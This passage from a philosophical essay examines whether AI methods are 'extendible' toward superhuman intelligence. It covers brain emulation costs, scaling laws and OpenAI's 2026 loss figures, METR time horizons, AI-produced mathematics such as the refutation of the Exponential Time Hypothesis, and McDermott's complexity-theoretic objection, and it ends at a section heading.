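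By their estimate, a single modern chip can already do the arithmetic for a mouse brain but lacks the memory to hold one, so computing speed is not the main obstacle. Mapping is expensive but getting cheaper. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, that imaging a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million and having people correct the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. AI has since cut the cost of correction to about that of imaging, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At the roughly $100 per neuron of recent zebrafish projects, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost more than $8 trillion.

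Missing knowledge is a harder problem than cost. A connectome shows which neurons connect but not how strongly or quickly they respond, and most connectomes lack the molecular detail that would help researchers work this out. Researchers therefore need recordings from living brains, but nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons simultaneously and individually. Such recordings of human brains won't be possible for the foreseeable future, so researchers would have to infer how the neurons behave from their structure, which they can't yet do even in worms. They also don't know which biological details an emulation can leave out.

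This weakens another of Chalmers's answers to Aleksander's objection about self-knowledge. Chalmers argued that brute-force emulation could reach the human level without much theory, and that the theory could come later from experiments on the emulation. That works if engineers can copy everything, but if they have to choose what to copy and infer the rest, they first need a good deal of theory about neurons, though not about the whole mind.

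Stanford researchers have begun a project that might avoid some of this work. They plan to collect brain data for five years and use it to train a "digital twin" of the human brain, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about its usefulness and feasibility. A model that learns to match recordings may well be a simulation in the sense above. If so, it would be a product of machine learning, and its success or failure would tell us little about emulation.

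The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation "likely a few decades away". Chalmers was more cautious, and thought that people could simulate individual cells and their connections very well by 2100, but allowed another century for the rest of the brain's structure and a century after that for the body and its surroundings. On either estimate, emulation will probably not produce the first human-level AI, since language models are already at or near that level.

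### From an emulation to AI+

If emulation did come first, it could still lead to AI+ indirectly. The most direct route is to modify the emulation. Koene (2011), who worked on emulation, argued that an emulation would give researchers access to every operation underlying a mind, so that they could make gradual, tentative changes to its abilities and even to what it finds rewarding. They could save a copy before each change and restore it if the change did harm, which is not possible in brain surgery. Most changes may do harm if human brains are at a local peak. But if the emulation starts at the level of the most intelligent human, one helpful change is enough to reach AI+. Each improvement would also make the system a less accurate emulation, so I would call this a new method that starts from emulation, not an extension of it.

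Researchers could also study the emulation and use what they learn to build a different system. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* suggests that emulations could help "reverse-engineer evolution's solutions to hard computational problems". This would avoid the local peak, since the new system needn't resemble a brain, but it might be slow. Biologists published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, and four decades later they still can't derive its behaviour from the diagram. A working emulation would be much easier to experiment on, but researchers could have full access to it and still not understand it.

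The remaining route is to use the emulation as an AI researcher. One emulated researcher at normal speed would add about as much as one more employee, but emulations that run faster than people, or in large numbers, could do more research. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers a related hope, that emulations could supply large amounts of trusted human thinking at a critical time. An emulated researcher would also need some other extendible method to work on. Human reproduction is a loose precedent for this route, since it produced the people who invented machine learning. That took a very long time, but an emulated researcher would start with everything the original knew.

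Modification does more than study or employment to support Chalmers's fallback claim that a non-extendible method would soon lead to an extendible one. Study might take longer than the few decades he allows, and employment mainly speeds up work people are already doing.

### Enhancing brains directly

People might also reach greater-than-human intelligence by enhancing their own brains, without first building a human-level machine. Chalmers lists genetic, surgical and educational methods, as well as drugs, implants, and surroundings so sophisticated that they become part of a person's thinking. He counts people with non-biological parts in their cognitive systems as artificial, so a sufficiently intelligent person with a brain implant would be an AI+. Such a person might find further enhancements that nobody else could, and so begin an intelligence explosion.

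Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, expects the biological core to limit brain enhancement. Biological processing is probably limited in speed, and the brain's architecture may limit what it can think, however good the equipment attached to it. Enhancement is therefore likely to be "at best a first stage". He thinks people will probably have to give up the biological core entirely to match non-biological systems in the long run. They could replace the brain part by part, or scan it into a computer and enhance it there, which amounts to modifying an emulation.

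## Whether machine learning is an extendible method

Chalmers was more hopeful about methods that don't start from a brain. In 2010 he expected direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all to prove extendible. Programmers can improve almost any program, so he saw no reason why one with human-level intelligence should be an exception. Of the three methods, only machine learning has since come close to human-level AI, so most of the evidence concerns it.

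### Direct programming and artificial evolution

Direct programming did pass the human level in chess. In 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its engineers roughly doubled its speed and reworked the hand-built rules it used to judge positions, and it won the rematch in 1997.

Programmers have had much less success with general intelligence. In the Cyc project, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, people wrote down common-sense knowledge as logical rules, and after decades and millions of entries they had nothing near human-level AI. They could always add another rule that they could state, but people can't state how they recognise a face or follow a joke. Chalmers claimed only that if programming produced human-level AI, people could soon go further. Cyc doesn't refute that, but it suggests that programming alone won't produce human-level AI.

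Artificial evolution imitates natural selection. A program generates many candidate designs, tests them, discards the worst, makes new candidates by altering and combining the rest, and repeats this for many generations. People can extend it with larger populations, more generations or better tests. Natural evolution shows that such a process can produce human intelligence, but repeating it would take an enormous amount of computation. In a 2020 report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra estimated that animal nervous systems performed around 10^41 operations over the course of evolution. That is a million billion times as many as the largest training runs of 2025 used.

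Developers now use artificial evolution mainly as a tool within machine learning. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a faster way to multiply certain matrices and sped up part of the training of Google's Gemini models, which generate its proposals.

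### More inputs or a better algorithm

Developers can extend machine learning by adding compute and data or by improving the algorithm. Adding compute and data means using more chips to train a larger network on more text, which takes money rather than new ideas. Improving the algorithm means getting a better model from the same amount of compute and data, for instance through a better network design, rule for adjusting the weights, or choice of training text. Both count as extending the method by the hill-climbing standard, because most of the method stays the same.

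A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun isolates the second kind of gain fairly well. Since May 2024, entrants have competed to train a small language model as fast as possible to a fixed standard of prediction on the same eight chips. By early 2025 they had cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. AI agents have since joined in, and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, attempts in its *Notes* to separate their contributions from people's. Some of the gain came from faster code rather than better learning, and a trick that helps a small network may do nothing for a very large one.

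In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that most of the seemingly different techniques AI developers use only harness the intelligence of a single predictor trained on a very large body of data. If he is right, a better predictor improves nearly everything that developers build on it.

### What a scaling law predicts

Developers measure a predictor by its loss, also called log-perplexity. They run the model on text it hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A probability of 1 contributes a loss of zero, one half contributes 0.69, and one tenth contributes 2.3, so a lower loss is better.

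A scaling law is a measured formula that relates loss to the inputs of training. The best-known version is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the size of the model in parameters (mostly the weights of its connections), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Researchers find the values of the other letters by training many models and fitting the formula to the results. The size term, A/N^a, is the extra loss from using a network too small to capture every pattern in the text. The data term, B/D^b, is the extra loss from training on too little text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data.

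The exponents determine how quickly the extra loss shrinks. If a is 0.34, multiplying the number of parameters by ten divides the size term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2. A second tenfold increase divides it by 2.2 again, leaving about a fifth of the original. Each tenfold increase adds ten times as many parameters as the one before but reduces the loss by less.

Researchers discovered this regularity in stages. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell smoothly as a power of compute, data and model size. The podcast CoRecursive uses their graphs to explain why "throwing GPUs at it", meaning more chips, just worked. Kaplan's team advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula above and concluded that developers should increase size and data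 in equal proportion. They tested this with a model called Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but trained on almost five times as much text. The fitted constants (E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, a = 0.34, b = 0.28) give these figures:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
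| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

The two models used about the same compute, and Chinchilla did better on nearly every test, so this was an improvement to the method.

Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so multiplying both by ten takes a hundred times the compute. With the 2022 constants, this roughly halves both terms. Training text may also run out. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Better algorithms can help with both problems, because the formula holds for one way of training, and a better way can have smaller constants or steeper exponents.

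### Why E is not a limit on ability

E mostly measures how unpredictable the text is, so it shouldn't be read as the point at which models stop getting more intelligent. If a letter-writer is equally likely to write "glad" or "pleased", even the best possible predictor gives each word a probability of one half and incurs a loss of 0.69 on that token. A machine that can't avoid this loss may still be able to prove theorems.

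Loss is also an average over every token, while success at a task can depend on very few of them. Suppose a model learns to predict the one difficult step in a long proof. Its average loss barely changes, but it can now produce a proof that it couldn't before. Very small reductions close to E might therefore bring large gains. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, reports that Pachocki acknowledges this weakness in his own measure, and also that nobody knows how low loss can go.

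E could still limit ability indirectly. If pre-training teaches a model only what helps it predict its training text, it can't teach anything the text gives no evidence of, and developers will need another source of improvement.

### OpenAI's loss figures

Pachocki's post of November 2026 gave outsiders a rare view of a leading developer's progress. OpenAI tests its base models (models after pre-training, before any further training) on code from its internal software. By KIberblick's account, loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, under 0.8 for current models and about 0.76 for a newer one. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically assigned the correct next token a probability of 37 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-4 and 47 per cent for the newest model. The losses are below the 1.69 in the 2022 formula because they were measured on a different kind of text, which has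 its own E.

The fall in loss was very uneven. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Anyone watching the base models alone might have concluded that the method had topped out, as Walsh had observed learning algorithms do. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ratio ranges from four to ten depending on how one fits the trend.

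We would ordinarily expect loss to fall more slowly over time, because if developers multiply their inputs by the same factor every year, under the formula they remove the same fraction of a shrinking remainder. So either OpenAI's inputs grew much faster than before, or its algorithms improved, or the measurements are misleading. OpenAI plotted its figures against time. Raschka would like to see them plotted against training compute, which would help to distinguish between the first two explanations.

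The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but accepts that it is possible, because OpenAI used little test data and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Anthropic's figures, which come from different models and data, are some evidence against an artefact. According to Techkoll, METR found that the loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

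Writing on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) proposes a more ordinary cause in *gw's Shortform*. gw notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it produced around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human research and then used compute it already had. If so, the steep part of the curve is a period of catching up and may not last.

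The cause of the drop matters little to the extension premise, provided the drop is real, because developers improved a method that had seemed to be stuck. Pachocki expects new abilities that change the field at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. From 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in about five or six months at the new rate and about three years at the old one. Either would easily count as "soon" in Chalmers's sense.

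### Gains that loss does not measure

AI models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025 even though OpenAI's loss barely moved. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pre-training losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Loss can't register such gains because, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out, it doesn't depend on the reinforcement-learning stage at all. (This is the Kaplan of the 2020 scaling laws, now Anthropic's chief science officer.)

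Adding this stage seems to have made progress faster, though its effect is hard to isolate. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to rise faster around the time developers used more reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning and used more compute for each answer. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. On that measure, models had no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, a setting that recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on.

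A comparison between companies supports the same conclusion. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, with fairly steady progress before and after each change. Each company may have sped up once, when it began large-scale training in reasoning. If so, a better algorithm can raise the rate of improvement, but the rate doesn't necessarily keep rising.

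The faster fall in loss during 2026, however, has not yet shown up in tests of ability. According to Techkoll, neither Epoch's capability index nor METR's shows a matching break. Researchers at METR suggest, only as a hypothesis, that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, so progress in this skill can raise test scores while loss stays nearly flat. Even so, nobody should treat a sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls as a sevenfold change in the growth of intelligence.

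METR's time horizons measure ability more directly. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model should complete with a given reliability, such as half the time. For the best public models, this was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and doubling about every 3.6 months. They also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

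These doublings aren't all equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes part of the earlier growth look more impressive than it was, but not the latest gains, which are well above that range.

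### Whether imitation stops at the human level

None of this yet shows that machine learning can go beyond human intelligence. A model that learns to predict human text learns to write what people would write. If most people get a question wrong, the most accurate prediction of their answer is a wrong answer. Improving the method might then produce only a better copy of human intelligence, as with brain emulation.

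A system trained to copy people can surpass them in some respects. A language model is trained on text from millions of people, so it can contain more knowledge than any one of them has. It can also avoid some of their mistakes. If a thousand mediocre chess players blunder in different positions, a program that always plays their most common move may play better than any one of them.

Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it, as Eliezer Yudkowsky has pointed out about language models. An author can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes, a model that reads the product has to factor it, which is vastly harder than multiplying. In principle, then, predicting human text could require more than human intelligence. But such passages make up a tiny part of the training data, and a model can do very well overall without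 learning to factor.

Reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes avoids the problem because it doesn't use human solutions as the standard. The model attempts a problem many times, and a checker, such as an answer key, a set of software tests or a proof verifier, marks each attempt. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely, whether or not a person would have thought of them.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo from October 2017 that learned without human games, was an early demonstration. It played against itself, starting with random moves. For each position, its network gave a probability for every move and an estimate of who would win. A search used these to look ahead and usually found better moves than the network's first choice. The training algorithm then adjusted the network to better predict the search's moves and the game's winner. The improved network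 made the next search stronger. After three days of training, the program won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

To test imitation directly, DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on expert human games. David Silver and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that this network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught program did, but that within a day the self-taught program was the stronger player.

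Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and random play always produces some wins to learn from. A language model that never solves a problem has no successes to learn from, so it needs pre-training that enables it to solve the problem at least occasionally. Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning adds little beyond this. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models, given enough attempts, solved at least as many problems as the same models after reinforcement learning, which had mainly made successful attempts more frequent. If that holds generally, much of the ability comes from pre-training, and it matters more whether pre-training and reinforcement learning together can go beyond what people have written.

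### Mathematics in 2026

Famous open problems are a good test because a model can't copy a solution that nobody has written. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the refutation came with a proof verified by the checking program Lean. Anthropic reported that one of its internal models had found the core of a separate refutation with no human input. AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. According to Techkoll, OpenAI announced in early December that a model had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions.

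Better pre-training seems to have contributed. KIberblick reports Pachocki's account that when OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared "one after another" in a single internal chat thread. This doesn't establish how much the base model contributed and how much came from the later training and reasoning. But the combined method has produced mathematics that the best human mathematicians had tried and failed to produce.

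The imitation ceiling is therefore not a general limit on machine learning. It is less clear whether these systems are already AI+ in mathematics. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and build theories that others find useful. Solving a famous problem tests little of this because someone else has chosen the question.

### Tasks without a checker

Reinforcement learning has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a direction for research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, but they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

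METR's tests give some support to both views. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. That is rapid improvement at a task with no simple checker, even if the designs aren't yet much use.

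Even in programming, a checker can miss much of what matters. METR's *Notes* for March 2026 report that software maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that recent AI agents write and that pass the automatic tests. According to KIberblick, the best coding agents in SWE-CoWork, a benchmark set in a simulated company, pass almost two thirds of the individual checks but fully complete only 8 of 101 tasks.

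Data from inside AI companies suggest the same. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's own figures for real work. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a strong objection to forecasts that treat METR's horizons as the length of job an AI can take over. It is a weaker objection to extendibility, because OpenAI's internal horizon still grew between June and October, though much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

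Developers can use people, or other models, as judges when there is no automatic checker. This brings back a version of the imitation ceiling, because the training can't favour a good idea that the judge fails to recognise. But the new ceiling should be higher. Many people who couldn't have written a great novel can tell that it is better than an ordinary one, so a model could learn to write better than its judges. Judges have more trouble with research plans, whose value may not become clear for years.

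Skills learned on checkable tasks may also carry over to other tasks. A model that has learned to find errors in its proofs might also find errors in a business plan. If enough skill carries over, developers can extend general intelligence by training on mathematics and code. Otherwise, the same training would produce a system with superhuman mathematical ability but ordinary judgement. Such a system would satisfy the version of Chalmers's argument that concerns one specific ability, but it would not be AI+ in his full sense. Present evidence favours something in between, since models are improving at open-ended tasks but remain much weaker at them than at checkable ones.

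### Multiplying the inputs for each gain

The remaining doubt is whether such a method counts as "easily" improved. Toby Ord argued in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the scaling laws, which people often cite as grounds for optimism, show very poor returns. On one of the 2020 graphs, loss falls very regularly as compute increases, but halving it from 6 to 3 takes a million times as much compute.

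The arithmetic is sound, and the later formula gives a similar result. Suppose a training run costs a billion dollars. Four tenfold increases in compute at constant prices would raise the cost to ten trillion, about a third of the yearly output of the United States. By the 2022 constants, that increase in compute would cut the loss above E to about a quarter of its starting value. Unless chips become much cheaper, adding inputs alone can therefore extend the method only a few steps further.

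How much this matters depends on what a small reduction in loss is worth. Between GPT-4 and the model with a loss of about 0.76, OpenAI reduced loss by only a sixth. Over the same period, its models went from usable step-by-step reasoning to solving open problems in mathematics, although a good deal of that improvement came from reinforcement learning. Ord acknowledges this in his title, where the paradox is that ability has improved strikingly despite poor returns in loss.

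Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for each step. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with about the same compute, and the speedrun's entrants reached the same loss in a fifteenth of the time. The million-fold figure assumes that developers only scale up the 2020 method, but they have also changed the method.

Ord has raised a related worry about cost. If newer models succeed at longer tasks only by using far more computation on each, their hourly cost could approach that of a human worker, and he thinks some models are already close. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues against this explanation of recent gains. One commenter there proposed checking whether the cost of completing tasks is doubling faster than the time horizon. If it is, the cost of replacing each hour of human work is rising.

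Chalmers judges how easily a method can be extended by the time it takes, not the cost, and on the evidence so far machine learning meets his standard. Developers have improved it repeatedly within a few years, and in mathematics they have already taken it beyond what people had achieved. The cost of extending it to open-ended judgement is much harder to estimate, because there is no agreed measure of judgement comparable to loss. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

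## Formal arguments that no method extends far

The evidence from machine learning shows how far developers have extended the method, but not how much further they can extend it. Several critics have tried to prove, using the mathematics of computation, that no method extends far enough for an intelligence explosion.

### McDermott's objection

Drew McDermott objected in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (2012) that no method is extendible without limit. (The journal printed a faulty draft by mistake, and he posted a corrected version on his Yale website.) He turned this objection into a mathematical claim in a separate report, *Theorem (informal statement)* (McDermott, 2012), which argues that methods of the kind Chalmers describes can exist only if two classes of computational problem, P and NP, are the same.

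It isn't obvious which premise McDermott's argument attacks. Awret's introduction to the commentaries lists him as a critic of the extension premise. Chalmers read him as attacking the amplification premise, and noted that he allowed for hundreds of AI+ systems. If Chalmers is right that McDermott allowed for these systems, McDermott had already granted the step that extendible methods are supposed to support.

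### P, NP and NP-complete problems

Suppose a host can invite any of three people, Ann, Ben and Cal, and has to meet three conditions:

1. Ann comes, or Ben comes, or Cal comes.
2. Ann stays away, or Ben stays away, or Cal comes.
3. Ann comes, or Ben comes, or Cal stays away.

There are eight possible guest lists, and inviting Ann and Cal meets every condition. With three people the host can try all the lists, but each extra person doubles the number of lists. With 100 people there are about 10^30. Checking one list is still easy, because the host only has to read the conditions once. Computer scientists call this kind of puzzle 3-SAT. The people are its variables, and each condition offers three alternatives.

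An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n^2 or n^3. P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can *check* a proposed solution in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether every problem in NP is also in P, that is, whether P = NP.

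3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that an algorithm can translate any problem in NP into a 3-SAT puzzle in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore give one for everything in NP, and P would equal NP. Most researchers think P does not equal NP. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives two reasons, though neither is a proof. Many people have looked for fast algorithms for NP-complete problems and failed, and it would be remarkable if one such algorithm solved all of NP.

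### What the theorem requires of a method

In their chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked on AI risk at the Singularity Institute, describe McDermott's formal definition of an extendible method. Each round of improvement must produce a program that can solve, in polynomial time, all the problems of a certain size in an NP-complete class, and that size must grow with the number of rounds. For example, the program from round one might solve every guest-list puzzle with up to ten people, the program from round two every puzzle with up to twenty, and so on without end.

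Such a method would make P equal to NP if each round took little computing time. To solve a puzzle with 1,000 people, we would run the method for 100 rounds and give the puzzle to the resulting program. The number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of people, so the total time would still be polynomial. This would work for puzzles of every size, so 3-SAT would be in P. Therefore, if P does not equal NP, no such method exists.

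The reasoning is sound, but the definition requires much more than Chalmers's. Each program has to solve every puzzle of its size, including any that an adversary designed to be hard, and the improvements must never stop. The second requirement is essential to the proof because whether P = NP depends on what happens as problems grow without limit. A method that people could improve a thousand times before reaching its limit would be extendible by Chalmers's definition, but would have no bearing on whether P = NP.

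### The replies to McDermott

Chalmers's reply that a small, finite extension is enough applies only to the extension premise. He added that his case for the amplification premise does not rely on extendibility, since he expects a succession of new methods, rather than a single one, to lead from human-level AI to AI++.

McDermott could have answered that this whole succession is one long method: build a system, let it find a better way to build systems, and repeat. Chalmers has no rule for counting methods that would exclude this. But this answer wouldn't save the theorem, because AI++ is a fixed distance above the most intelligent human, however large, so even the whole succession covers only a finite distance.

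Muehlhauser and Salamon objected to the other demand. An intelligence explosion requires a program to improve until it vastly outperforms humans, and as far as anyone knows, even the most intelligent humans can't solve NP-complete problems efficiently. So a method could take machines from the average human level to the highest without producing one that solves 3-SAT in polynomial time. Muehlhauser reported that he sent McDermott this rebuttal and that McDermott agreed with it.

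Finding a reasonably short formal proof is a problem in NP, because a computer can check a proposed proof quickly. If P = NP, there would in theory be an efficient way to find such a proof for any theorem that has one. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls writing in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of the proofs in his papers. He did not imagine that within five years AI would find the proofs itself, which it has done without an efficient algorithm for NP-complete problems. He now thinks we are running out of practical problems, other than breaking codes, for which we would still need P = NP.

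### Gwern on computational complexity

A looser version of the objection, which doesn't depend on McDermott's definition, is that most tasks that call for intelligence are computationally hard. On this view, the work they take rises so steeply with their size that even a far better machine could handle only slightly larger problems than people can, so superhuman intelligence would make little difference. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that nearly every step of this argument is doubtful.

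The main fault in these arguments is that hardness results usually concern exact solutions in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is in general at least as hard as any problem in NP, yet researchers have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly. By 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. Gwern also cites a planning program that translated satellite scheduling into a satisfiability problem with almost 20 million variables and found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation.

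Gwern's list of hard problems includes training neural networks, the example most relevant to extendible methods. Finding the best possible weights for a large network may well be hopeless, but developers only need better weights than they had last year.

Gwern also points out that complexity classes ignore differences in speed and resources. This reply is weaker, because if a problem with n variables takes 2^n steps, a machine a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more variables in the same time. Extra speed helps much more when the work grows as a modest power of the problem's size, or when an approximate answer is enough.

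Ramez Naam had used a similar argument about the design of minds. He calculated that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. (The square root of 2 is about 1.4, which is 70 per cent of 2.) Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself to get a successor 100 per cent as intelligent, and that Naam assumes it has only a fixed amount of computation. Naam's squared difficulty is a guess. He is right that the outcome depends on how fast the difficulty of design rises, but we can't learn that rate from complexity theory.

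Gwern also argues that small advantages add up. Based on their ratings, the best chess program of 2016 should score about 94 per cent in single games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and Gwern calculates that it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. This is a good reason to expect that slightly superhuman machines would matter a great deal, but it doesn't show whether anyone can build them.

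Complexity may still put some tasks out of reach. Cryptographers try to design codes that are hard to break in the typical case, not just the worst one, and a nearly correct key is usually useless. But a machine that couldn't break such a code might still be more intelligent than any human. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who makes the general point that robots would need only better rules of thumb than ours to defeat humanity, not the ability to solve arbitrary NP problems.

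### What remains of McDermott's doubts

Muehlhauser accepted that the rebuttal did not cover everything in McDermott's paper. It left out McDermott's complaint that Chalmers never showed that existing methods are extendible *enough*. That criticism was fair in 2012. It has since been answered in one field, mathematics, but it still stands for open-ended judgement.

McDermott also suspected that successive gains in intelligence could shrink, with intelligence approaching a limit. This is more of a problem for a long series of improvements than for the short one that leads to AI+. He saw little reason to think that AI++ is possible, and Chalmers concedes that he has no conclusive argument that it is. But McDermott thought it would be surprising if the lowest level of intelligence that can sustain a civilisation were also the highest possible. That is a reason to expect that intelligence can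 exceed ours, though it doesn't indicate by how much.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P does not equal NP, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time, but the best one might still be much faster than exponential. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that it isn't. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2^(cn) steps to deal with n variables. OpenAI's refutation of October 2026 consists of an algorithm that beats this. As Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity, its running time, apart from a polynomial factor, is 2 raised to a power of the order of:

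n × (log log n) / √(log n)

The fraction that multiplies n keeps shrinking as n grows, so it eventually falls below any c, and the hypothesis is false. But it shrinks slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring a constant factor, it equals 1 at 65,536 variables and doesn't fall to one half until 2^256, or about 10^77, variables.

The algorithm is useless in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider worked out from its design that it tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (a clause is one condition of the puzzle). No computer could store such an input. Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat the technique used in today's practical programs, which learn a new condition from each dead end and use it to avoid similar dead ends.

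The refutation doesn't change the status of McDermott's condition. The new algorithm takes far longer than polynomial time, so P versus NP is still open. It also doesn't speed up every problem in NP. For example, translating the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the speedup is lost.

The refutation does make the failure of human experts weaker evidence that a problem is hard. Researchers had failed for decades to find such an algorithm, which was one reason to believe the hypothesis, just as similar failures are a reason to believe that P does not equal NP. An AI model then found one. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own model needed 14 million tokens of output to find the core of a second. Anyone who argues that AI can't go far because some problem is hard now has to allow for the possibility that AI will show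 the problem is easier than people thought.

Another result, by contrast, gives McDermott's assumption some indirect support. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP does not equal VNP. This is an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P does not equal NP, and theorists had seen it as a warm-up for that claim since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers with formulas that differ only in some plus and minus signs. The determinant takes only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, but the new proofs show that the permanent needs more.

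Nobody has published an answer to P versus NP, though *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports speculation about unpublished results. An answer would matter little to the extension premise, because a proof that P does not equal NP would rule out only the unlimited methods that McDermott defined, and a proof that they are equal would remove his objection.

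### Bringsjord's classes of machine

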